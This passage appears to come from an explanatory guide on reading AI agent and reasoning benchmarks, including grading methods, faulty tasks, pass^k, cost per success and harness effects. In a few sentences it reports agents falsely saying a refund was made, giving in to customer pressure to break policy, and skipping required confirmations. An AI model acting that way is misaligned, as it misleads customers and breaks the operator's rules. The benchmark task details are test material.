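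In one of the shop tasks, a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money and wants to know both amounts. The only correct change to the database is the return of the bottle, and the agent's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64".

This method allows more variation than a check on each request, because the agent can look up anything and word its messages freely. It would also expose the false assurance about Larkfield's refund, because an unpaid refund leaves the database in the wrong state. But it can miss a breach of procedure. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could process a return without the explicit confirmation the policy requires and still pass, because the database ends up the same either way.

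An average score can also hide how an agent responds to pressure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 13 models on the airline tasks and singles out 13 tasks in which the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two were about equally likely to complete a task five times out of five. Both models are old, and another model identified the breaches, so the exact ratio doesn't matter much. But Larkfield's customers will certainly argue, and the team could not have learned from the usual score which of these models to avoid.

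The successor, τ²-bench, covers a shop, an airline and a telecom company. Its graders use the database comparison and also check the agent's actions and what it tells the customer.

### LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas: checking the answer

Other benchmarks use real tools instead of a simulated shop. They connect models to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which a program that offers tools is called a server. LiveMCPBench has 95 tasks and 527 tools. Every time someone runs the benchmark, a model first writes a new list of key points that a good attempt should cover. A model judge then grades each attempt by reading its record and final answer.

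In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tried to make this sort of judging more consistent. Most of them work at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. Their benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 36 servers and 220 tools. Each task offers the model between 6 and 37 tools, but it needs only 2 to 8 of them, and the rest are plausible distractions. The prompt doesn't name any of the tools. Larkfield's agent would face a similar problem if it had to find the refund tool among others for credits, exchanges and cancellations.

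Each task also has a fixed list of claims, 4.7 on average, that a correct answer should contain. A model judge gives each claim 1 point if the answer fully contains it, half a point if it partly does, and none if it doesn't. The answer passes if the average score across claims is at least 0.75. How the model reached the answer doesn't affect the score, so an unusual but successful choice of tools gets full credit.

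This threshold can be too generous for a refund. Suppose the five claims for the cracked table are the order number, the item, the rule that allows a refund, the amount and the payment method. An answer that gets only the amount wrong scores 0.8 and passes. Scoring only the final answer makes sense when the user wants information, but Larkfield's customer wanted a refund, and an agent might pass by saying it had made one when it hadn't.

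Bandi and colleagues had three different models judge all the answers, and each model's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points depending on the judge. Muse Spark led with 82.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 79.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 78.2%. Opus 4.7 came second, third or fifth depending on the judge. Bandi and colleagues reasonably treat small differences near the top as uncertainty in the grading. They also measured time, which separates the leaders more clearly. Muse Spark averaged 121 seconds per task and Opus 4.7 averaged 71, a difference that a customer in a chat window would notice.

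Bandi and colleagues published 500 of their tasks and kept another 500 private. Nineteen of the 20 models did better on the public half, by as much as 9.6 points. Contamination is one possible explanation, but the public tasks might simply be easier. Easier tasks would raise every model's score, though probably not equally. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 4.8 for Anthropic's, but with only 500 tasks in each half, chance alone can move one model's gap by several points. The researchers call the gaps a reason to investigate and do not claim that any model had memorized the answers. Scores on the private half are the safer basis for a buyer comparing two companies' models.

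### How often experts disagreed with the graders

In the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, three experts reviewed the full records of 496 attempts, including the tool calls and their effects, and judged whether each attempt had achieved what the user wanted. Their judgments differed from the official grader's on 92 attempts, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | Grader | Model tested | Tasks | Disagreements |
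|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | Database and message checks | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge with fixed claims | MiniMax M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Request and state checks | MiniMax M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge with new criteria each run | MiniMax M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

In eight of the 11 disagreements on τ²-bench, the grader had failed a successful attempt, and in the other three it had passed an unsuccessful one. In one wrongly failed attempt, the user canceled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent made the right tool calls and correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708, but the grader was searching for "1628", a total that included the flights the user was canceling. In one wrongly passed attempt, the user wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation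 to a person without returning anything. The attempt passed because the grader's expected result was an unchanged database.

Some graders that use a model judge gave credit for work the agent never completed, or checked only its answer when the task required an action.

LiveMCPBench scores were also unstable. When Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same set-up 23 times, the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Two runs picked at random would typically differ by about six points, which is much less than the full range but still more than the gap between many neighbors on a leaderboard. The scores varied at least as much as they would if every task were a weighted coin toss, which would give a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. Some of the variation comes from the agent, which acts differently from run to run, and some from the judge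 and its changing criteria. Separating the two would require grading the same attempts repeatedly, which the experiment didn't do.

The audit has other limits. It tested only one model on each benchmark, so it shows that scores can be wrong but not that rankings are. The reviews took 89 hours in total, or less than four minutes per expert for each attempt if all three read everything. The paper also presents the flight example as a retail task, which suggests some carelessness.

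Two of the four authors work at CoreThink AI, and the paper offers a replacement benchmark, Tool-Veritas. A program first checks whether the required changes happened, and a model judges only matters such as the quality of the agent's messages. The model can't overrule a failed check. Experts agreed with the benchmark's verdicts on 401 of 420 attempts, or 95.5%, and in all 19 disagreements the benchmark had been too strict. This design is sensible for refunds, but the comparison makes it look better than it should, because the tasks are different and seem fairly easy. Even GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, passed more than 80% of them, and easy tasks probably leave fewer doubtful cases.

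### Faulty tasks in τ-bench and their repair

A grader that works as designed can also give wrong results if its answer key is wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* leaderboard carries a warning that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems. The count comes from *SABER*, by Amazon researchers Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025).

In one airline task, the policy says that a passenger with a delayed flight can get a compensation certificate only after changing or canceling the reservation. The passenger doesn't want to do either, but the answer key requires the agent to issue a $150 certificate anyway. The answer key for a retail task requires the agent to exchange a product for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids. An agent that follows the rules fails both tasks. A team that chooses the model with the best score could therefore be choosing one that breaks policy.

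The faults lowered the scores a great deal. The best accuracy is 58.8% on the original leaderboard and 83.1% on Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps only the other 26 tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues, four of whom are at Princeton University, checked the tasks themselves and found 25 faulty ones. Nine had answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these tasks, the models' average chance of completing a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that they had managed this on fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks. Some of the improvement was inevitable because the search for faults had started with tasks that nearly every model failed. But the researchers then checked each task by hand, and problems such as contradictory answer keys are faults regardless of how the researchers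 found them.

The two lists, of 24 and 25 tasks, have only 20 tasks in common, and 29 tasks are on at least one list. When Kirgis and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for faults, the models flagged 35 and 33 tasks respectively. People who know a benchmark well can evidently disagree about whether a task is fair, and having a model check a task is not yet a substitute for reading it.

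Amazon's researchers released a corrected version called τ-Bench Verified. Sierra later repaired the airline, retail and telecom tasks, using Amazon's work on τ²-bench and suggestions from others, including Anthropic. It announced the repairs in *τ³-Bench*. As with SWE-bench, scores under one name may therefore come from different versions: the original tasks, a repaired set or Princeton's 26 tasks.

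### What the older tasks can still separate

Repairing the tasks also made it clearer how many of them current models can complete. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that frontier models routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Stanford AIMS's database entry *tau2-bench* marks that benchmark as saturated.

The airline set is also small. In a single run of the τ²-bench airline tasks reported in Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations from the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5 scored 58.0% with a standard error of 7.1 points. A five-point lead on this test is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

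A saturated benchmark can still have other uses. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many providers, says it runs *τ²-Bench* to compare providers, not models' abilities. Its page for the benchmark showed GPT-5.1 in first place on the airline tasks, with 80.0%, on November 20, 2026, about a year after the model came out. But on MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.1 passed only 50.1% of tasks, against 70.6% for GPT-5.4. A developer who used OpenRouter's ranking to pick the best model for tool calling would be misusing it.

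Sierra responded to saturation by releasing a set of banking tasks in March 2026. The agent has to search 698 internal documents for the right procedures, and a typical task draws on about 19 documents and requires nine or ten tool calls. At first, GPT-5.2 passed 25.5% of the tasks. It passed only about 40% even when Sierra gave it the relevant documents, so finding them was only part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5, since succeeded by GPT-6, later reached 37.4%. Larkfield's refund policy fits on a few pages and is included with every message, so the older retail tasks resemble its work more closely, even though they no longer separate the best models. The banking tasks would be more useful to the team if it planned to let the agent search the company's whole archive of procedures.

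### Where strong models still fail

On MCP-Atlas, most failures now happen after the model has used its tools correctly. Bandi and colleagues used an automated process to assign a main cause to each of about 6,900 failures across 20 models. Tool-use errors, such as malformed requests, the wrong tool or no tool at all, accounted for 36.7%. In the other 63.3%, the model had misunderstood the task, stopped too early, or drawn a wrong conclusion from what the tools returned. These other causes accounted for between 65% and 73% of failures in the top three models.

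The causes of failure also change between versions. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped too early in 36.3% of its failures, compared with 3.8% for Opus 4.7, while faulty conclusions from the evidence rose from 8.7% of failures to 25.0%. An automated process labeled the failures, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that Larkfield should reread its failed conversations after an upgrade. Instructions that kept the old model from giving up may not help a new one that finds the right order but misreads the refund limit.

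Some models did fail at the mechanics of calling tools. OpenAI's o3 Pro, which does very well on mathematics and coding benchmarks, passed only 44.5% of the tasks and made no tool calls in 40.1% of its failures. Evidently, a model that reasons well won't always look things up when it needs to.

Some mistakes also reduce an agent's chance of success more than others. Cuadron and colleagues separated actions that change something, such as a cancellation, from those that only read information. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. An agent with an 80% chance of success would drop to about 14% after one such error in a change, and to about 76% after one in a lookup. Much of this difference comes from the grading, since τ-bench compares databases and only changes affect a database,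 but Larkfield's accountant would grade the agent in much the same way.

They therefore propose that an agent ask for confirmation just before it changes anything. Such changes made up only 14% to 18% of actions, so the user would face few interruptions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of 15 models, found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules on τ-bench. Recent models broke the rules less often overall.

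### pass^k: how often a model succeeds every time

A model that handles the cracked table correctly today may get it wrong tomorrow. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the probability that a model succeeds on all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks:

pass^k = average of pᵏ over all tasks

Here p is the model's chance of success on one attempt at a particular task. With k = 1, this is the ordinary pass rate. With a larger k, it depends on how the failures are spread, as three agents with the same 90% pass rate show:

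| Chance of success on each task | Pass rate | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% |

The 43% in the first row is 0.9⁸. In the second row, half the tasks contribute 100% and the other half contribute 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the average is 58%.

If Larkfield's requests were like these tasks, the team could set aside the third agent's failures as easily as the gift-card orders. With the second agent, it could limit its checks to half the requests. The first agent's failures might occur in any request.

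Pass^8 measures whether an agent would handle the same request correctly eight times. Larkfield needs that consistency if two customers with identical cracked tables are to get identical refunds. A pass^8 of 43% doesn't measure the chance of getting through the next eight customers without a mistake, because those customers will make different requests. If the requests are a random mix, that chance is 43% for all three agents, regardless of their pass^8 scores.

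Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they estimate pass^k from repeated attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds on nine of ten attempts at a task. There are 45 ways to choose eight of those attempts, and nine of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 for that task is 9/45, or 20%. The evaluator then averages these estimates over all the tasks. The estimate for a single task is very rough, but the average isn't biased upward or downward.

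Published results show that success is usually concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-5.5's pass^4 on Sierra's banking tasks was 20.6%. If its 37.4% pass rate had applied equally to every task, pass^4 would have been only 2%. So it could do a sizable group of tasks nearly every time, but almost never succeeded at many others. A developer who knew what the reliable tasks had in common could give the agent only tasks of that kind.

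Models with similar averages can also differ in consistency. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and gave every model a consistency score, which is 1 if all the attempts at each task end the same way and near 0 if they split about evenly. On the clean airline tasks, one agent had an accuracy of 72.3% and a consistency of 0.58, while another had 73.8% and 0.46. The first looks like the better choice for unsupervised refunds, despite its slightly lower accuracy. But an agent can also raise its consistency score by failing the same tasks every time. Another agent scored 0.69 with an accuracy of only 32.1%. Pass^k is the safer number to choose by, because failing consistently doesn't raise it.

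Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much less than accuracy across models released over 24 months. Their reliability score combines consistency with other qualities, such as whether a model handles reworded requests and whether its stated confidence matches its results. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study covers only two benchmarks and used one harness for each, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere, but it is a good reason not to assume that a more accurate model will also be more reliable.

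How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. Larkfield's coding agent is an assistant in this sense, but nobody reviews a $140 refund before it is paid. For refunds, the team would need to run each test request several times with every candidate model. Eight attempts at each of 100 requests would take 800 conversations per model.

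## What do reasoning benchmarks and reasoning settings tell a developer?

Reasoning benchmarks consist of hard questions with known answers. They don't include customers, policies or databases, and hardly any of the questions resemble handling a furniture refund. A good score could indicate to Larkfield that a model reasons well in general, which is useful if the models on the team's list still score differently on the benchmark.

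### GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. Vals AI, a company that tests models, states on its *GPQA Diamond* results page that a question was included if the experts who checked it answered correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, both tiny fractions of a second. The model has to pick which of four possible energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. States that short-lived have slightly blurred energies, so only the largest difference is large enough.

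On September 1, 2026, the top 20 models on Vals AI's list for one benchmark scored between 91.7% and 95.5%. Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

Humanity's Last Exam covers more subjects, with thousands of questions in mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. Each has a clear answer that a quick internet search won't find. The best score at launch was 8.3%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), and by February 2026 it was 48.4%. Human experts get about 90% in their own fields. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page ranks Claude Fable 5 first at 55.5%, but OpenAI lists the same model at 63.8% "with tools". Tools probably explain most of that difference. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says that many rankings leave out tool use and often mix scores on the full exam with scores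 on its text-only questions.

FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems. A typical one takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The model can run Python code while it works, and it gets a point only if its final answer is correct. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of Tier 4, the hardest set, and each spent weeks on a problem from their own field. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated.

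OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model, includes scores on all three benchmarks:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | FrontierMath Tier 4, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | not given | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 65.0% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 63.6% | 73.2% |

Astra ranks first on two of the benchmarks and last of the three models on the other, so the best reasoning model depends on which questions a buyer needs it to answer.

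### Errors in FrontierMath's first version

The 97.6% score is on a corrected set of FrontierMath problems. 量子位 reports that OpenAI had found more errors in the benchmark than expected, and Epoch AI then audited all of it. Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag doubtful problems, which mathematicians then reviewed. In June 2026 it corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the benchmark. It puts the error rate at 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for Tier 4. Those rates are higher than OpenAI's estimate for SWE-Bench Pro, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted the FrontierMath problems.

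Older scores therefore need adjusting. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the first version of Tier 4. If 40% of the problems were faulty and it got no credit for any of them, it solved about 63% of the sound ones. Epoch AI makes similar corrections when it combines old scores with new ones. Assuming no credit for faulty problems seems safer here than it would be for SWE-Bench Pro, where some broken tasks were too easy. On Tier 4, a model would have to give the same wrong answer as the answer key, which is unlikely.

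Another worry is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see many of the problems and solutions. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI at the time had all 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 but lacked the solutions to 53 of them, and it had neither the problems nor the solutions for 20 of the 48 in Tier 4. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of the problems whose solutions Epoch AI had held back and 52% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had never seen and 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. A large advantage from access would probably have shown up in both comparisons, but Tier 4's 48 problems are a small sample, and GPT-5.4 Pro is an earlier model than Astra.

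### How a sound benchmark stops separating models

A kitchen scale that goes up to five kilograms may be perfectly accurate, but it can't show which of two sofas is heavier. Benchmarks have the same limitation at both ends. As Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out, a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, and a very good model and an even better one both score 100%. Only models in between can be compared. Their description of the range amounts to a formula much like the one that the Stanford AIMS Lab fitted to DeepSWE:

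expected score = σ(s × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. The slope, s, determines how quickly scores rise as models improve.

Suppose the slope is 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and one that is half a unit more capable scores 62%. Models that are 3 and 3.5 units above the difficulty score 95% and 97%, so the same gap in capability produces a difference of 2 points instead of 12. On a test with 198 questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points for a score near 50% and about 1.5 points for a score near 95%. The standard error is less than half as large near the top, but the difference between the models is only a sixth as large, so they are harder to tell apart.

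FrontierMath Erdős is at the other end of the range, with 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AIs a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four AIs solved none. This test can't rank those four, though they probably differ a good deal in mathematical ability.

Whether a benchmark is saturated also depends on which models a team is comparing. Astra scores so high on the revised Tier 4 that a better model could score only slightly higher, but the benchmark still shows a 24-point gap between Astra and Opus 5. GPQA Diamond no longer separates Opus 5 from Fable 5.1, although they are almost 15 points apart on Tier 4.

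A team that needed answers to science questions like those in GPQA Diamond could still use its scores by treating the top models as equals and choosing on price and speed. On Vals AI's list, MiniMax-M3 scores 92.7% and costs $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, while Fable 5.1 scores 93.4% and costs $10 and $50. But MiniMax-M3 took more than four and a half minutes per question, while Gemini 3.7 Flash took under nine seconds and scored 93.9%.

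Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that reasoning tests remain useful because they can help explain why an agent fails at practical work. It suggests making them harder in new ways, such as by adding pictures. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labeled the parts of an IKEA product, gave models the manual, and asked which step first used each part. The best models scored about 40% in May 2026. The test was informal and used only one piece of furniture, but it is closer to Larkfield's work than anything in GPQA Diamond if the shop's customers ask for help with assembly.

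### How accurately makers report their scores

Model makers have a reason to exaggerate their scores, so Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own results for eight models from 2023 to 2025, each from a different company. None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was for Llama 4 Maverick, which had a published score of 69.8% and scored 67.0% in Epoch's test. The ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, described earlier, seems unusual.

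For one of the eight, Mistral's model, the published score came from another evaluator. Makers reported the other seven scores themselves. Six of those were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven were 1.1 points higher on average, which chance could easily explain. Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a published score had to be off by roughly 4 to 6 points before the test would count it as different. The comparison is good evidence against gross exaggeration, but it is too imprecise to detect a difference of a point or two, which is all that separates most of the current leaders.

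Newer scores also agree. Five models, four of them from OpenAI's competitors, appear in both OpenAI's September table and Vals AI's list, and each model's two GPQA Diamond scores differ by at most one point. Scores near the maximum have less room to differ, but there is no sign that OpenAI understated its rivals' results. The table also includes several benchmarks on which another model outscores Astra.

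A company can mislead buyers with accurate scores by publishing only the favorable ones. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem in the scores it collects from AI companies, and it adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, both of which include unfavorable scores.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Those scores go into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places 264 models on one scale using 59 benchmarks. The index is based on item response theory, a method educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

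Epoch AI first adjusts the scores so that random guessing counts as zero and, where it knows a benchmark's error rate, so that the highest score a model could fairly get counts as one. It then uses the S-shaped formula to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. Models tested on several benchmarks link models that have no benchmark in common. If models A and B were both tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, Epoch AI can compare A with C through B's two results. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and any model's value can shift a little when new results come in.

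A single scale makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and they do. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models, using a measure that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. This is probably the best argument for taking public scores seriously, since it suggests that a strong model will usually be strong at untested work too. But Epoch AI warns that the figures are higher when a benchmark covers models released years apart, because a new model beats a very old one at almost anything. Larkfield is choosing among models released within a few months of each other, and the rankings of those models may be much less similar across benchmarks.

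In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166, followed by Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Epoch AI also calculates a software engineering version, which keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates each model's capability from software benchmarks alone, as *Domain-specific ECI* explains. Fable 5.1 leads Astra 167 to 164 on that version. Most generations of Claude models have likewise done better on software than their general scores would suggest, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). Larkfield should give the software version more weight for its coding agent.

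Even that lead is small. Epoch AI's data put GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, with an apparent margin of error from 158.4 to 170.3. Ho and colleagues, whose work Google DeepMind's researchers funded and took part in, also acknowledge that one number oversimplifies a model's capability.

The ranking at the top can also depend on how a publisher builds its index. OpenAI's table gives results from version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in which Fable 5.1 leads Astra 65.7 to 61.2. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced its own results for Astra on September 9, the two models were tied at 53. These scores are so much lower than those in OpenAI's table that they probably come from a different version of the index.

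A newer model can also score higher overall but do worse on some tasks. In the September 9 results, Astra was six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol overall but about 45 Elo points behind it on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of office work that uses the rating system from chess. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means that GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, would win about 56% of comparisons. A team that uses a model for office work might therefore regret upgrading.

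### When more reasoning effort helps

Most of the scores above are for a model at one reasoning effort level. Claude Opus 5 has five levels, from low to max, and uses high by default, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A team choosing between two models with five levels each has ten options to compare.

Effort levels differ a lot in price. On the tasks in the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost $0.82 per task at low effort and $3.26 at max. At each of Astra's levels, no other model scored higher for the same price or less. Fable 5.1 at max effort got the same score as Astra at max but cost $7.63 per task, largely because it produced almost three times as many tokens.

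Vals AI's list shows what reasoning did for some older models on GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65.2% in 9 seconds | 84.3% in 68 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.6% in 14 seconds | 85.9% in 139 seconds |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% in 47 seconds | 80.3% in 260 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 81.6% in 19 seconds | 76.5% in 24 seconds |

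With reasoning on, Grok gained 19 points and DeepSeek only four, and both took several times as long. Gemini did slightly worse, though the drop is small enough to be chance. It used about 6,300 tokens per question with the setting on or off, so it was apparently writing out its reasoning in its answers even with the setting off.

Raising an already high reasoning setting may add little. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) compares the model's high and max settings on two sets of abstract puzzles. On the harder set, the score rose from 88.3% to 90.4%. On the easier set, it was 97.5% at both settings, which left little room for improvement.

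FrontierCode scores code by whether a maintainer would merge it, and models can do worse on it at their highest reasoning settings than at medium. Claude Opus 5.5's best score on version 1.1 was 54.6%, at medium effort, according to LLM Reference, a site that tracks Cognition's published data. Its predecessor, Opus 5, reportedly also scored lower above medium effort in July 2026. This may be because a model with more time makes more changes, and maintainers dislike changes they didn't ask for. OpenAI seems to have considered this when it ran Astra on FrontierCode, because it told the model to avoid unrelated cleanup, unnecessary complexity and excessive test files.

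Developers rarely see these differences because publishers tend to report only the score from the best reasoning setting. OpenAI's table gives "the maximum at any effort", and Lu and colleagues do the same for FrontierCode, as does Epoch AI in its index. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, but a developer who keeps the default setting may get worse results.

Picking a model's best score across reasoning levels also inflates it slightly, because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose a model would average 93% at all five levels, and chance moves each measured score independently, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the five would average about 94.7%, while an equally good model with only one level would average 93%.

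### What a successful task costs

Teams choosing among these options must weigh accuracy against price. Suppose model A costs $0.40 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while model B costs $0.15 and succeeds 60% of the time. A and B could also be one model at two levels of effort. Dividing the price by the success rate gives the cost per success, which is $0.50 for A and $0.25 for B.

B looks like the better buy, but this calculation treats failures as free apart from the price of the attempt. If someone has to repair each failure, the cost is:

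cost per task = cost per attempt + (share of failures × cost of a repair)

If a repair costs $5, A costs $0.40 + 0.2 × $5 = $1.40 per task, and B costs $0.15 + 0.4 × $5 = $2.15. A is cheaper whenever a repair costs more than $1.25. Having an employee sort out a refund would probably cost Larkfield more than that, even if it took only a few minutes.

Delay can reverse the result again. If A takes a minute longer than B and an engineer who costs $60 an hour waits for it, the extra minute adds a dollar to A's cost and makes B cheaper. The delay adds no labor cost if the engineer doesn't have to wait.

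The cost per success also assumes that a failed attempt can be repeated until it works. That is true if B has a 60% chance of succeeding on every task, but if B always succeeds on 60% of tasks and never on the rest, repeating its failures wastes money.

Larkfield could instead try B first and send only its failures to A. Suppose A can do everything B can, plus half of what B can't. The team would pay $0.15 for every task, another $0.40 for the 40% that go to A, and another $5 for the 20% that both models fail, an average of $1.31 per task. That is a little less than using A alone, but it works only if the team has a cheap and reliable way to detect B's failures. The coding agent's tests might catch some of them. A wrong refund might go unnoticed until the customer complains.

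The same calculation applies to effort settings. Raising Astra from low to max added $2.44 per task in Artificial Analysis' tests. If a failed coding task costs Larkfield $50 of an engineer's time, the max setting pays for itself only if it raises the success rate by about five percentage points. If a failed refund costs $5 to repair, the rate would have to rise by about 49 points. A refund is probably a smaller job than the tasks in the index, so both settings would cost less, but the team would have to measure its own costs and success rates at each level to choose one.

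## Why does the same model get different scores?

Besides reasoning effort, other settings such as the harness can change a model's score. Claude Opus 4.5 has at least four published scores on SWE-Bench Pro, spanning almost ten points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives 45.9% for a standardized harness and 55.4% for Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. The Center for AI Safety measured 51.4% in another harness, and Anthropic reported 51.6%.

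### The agent harness

Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

One reason is that makers train their models to work with particular tools. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that in Epoch AI's own runs, some models often couldn't call the harness's tools, so those attempts failed. DeepSeek had reported a score of 57.6% for a version of its R1 model in a harness called Agentless, but the same model scored 33% in Epoch AI's harness.

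The Center for AI Safety ran three OpenAI models on SWE-Bench Pro in two harnesses. Terminus-2 gives a model only a command line, and Codex is OpenAI's own coding product.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Score OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

The smallest model gained almost 15 points from Codex, and the largest gained only four. The choice of harness can also reverse a comparison between companies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, six points ahead of GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 was four points ahead in the companies' self-reported scores.

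Some newer models depend less on the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a repaired, 642-task version of the benchmark and tested three open models on it in three harnesses. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored at least 95% in every harness, so their scores had little room to vary. But both were also fairly steady on the 51 hardest tasks. Kimi K3 solved 41 to 45 of these, depending on the harness, while Inkling solved 21 to 32.

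Token use varied more between harnesses than scores did. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a fortyfold difference between harnesses for Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, though pass rates differed by at most eight points. The fortyfold figure probably overstates the difference in price, because the harnesses may count tokens differently and the totals for the two that used the most tokens include cached tokens, which are cheaper.

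Vats and Golev also found that agents failed differently in each harness, whichever model they used. Agents in Goose tended to stop when stuck, while agents in OpenHands more often submitted a plausible but wrong solution. Larkfield's engineers would probably prefer the agent that stops, even if its pass rate were slightly lower. The experiment had only 50 tasks, though, so these patterns are tentative.

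The evidence for tool calling is thinner. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on τ-bench's shop tasks ranged from 40% to 67% across four harnesses. The test used 15 tasks with one attempt each, so chance alone could move a score by about 13 points.

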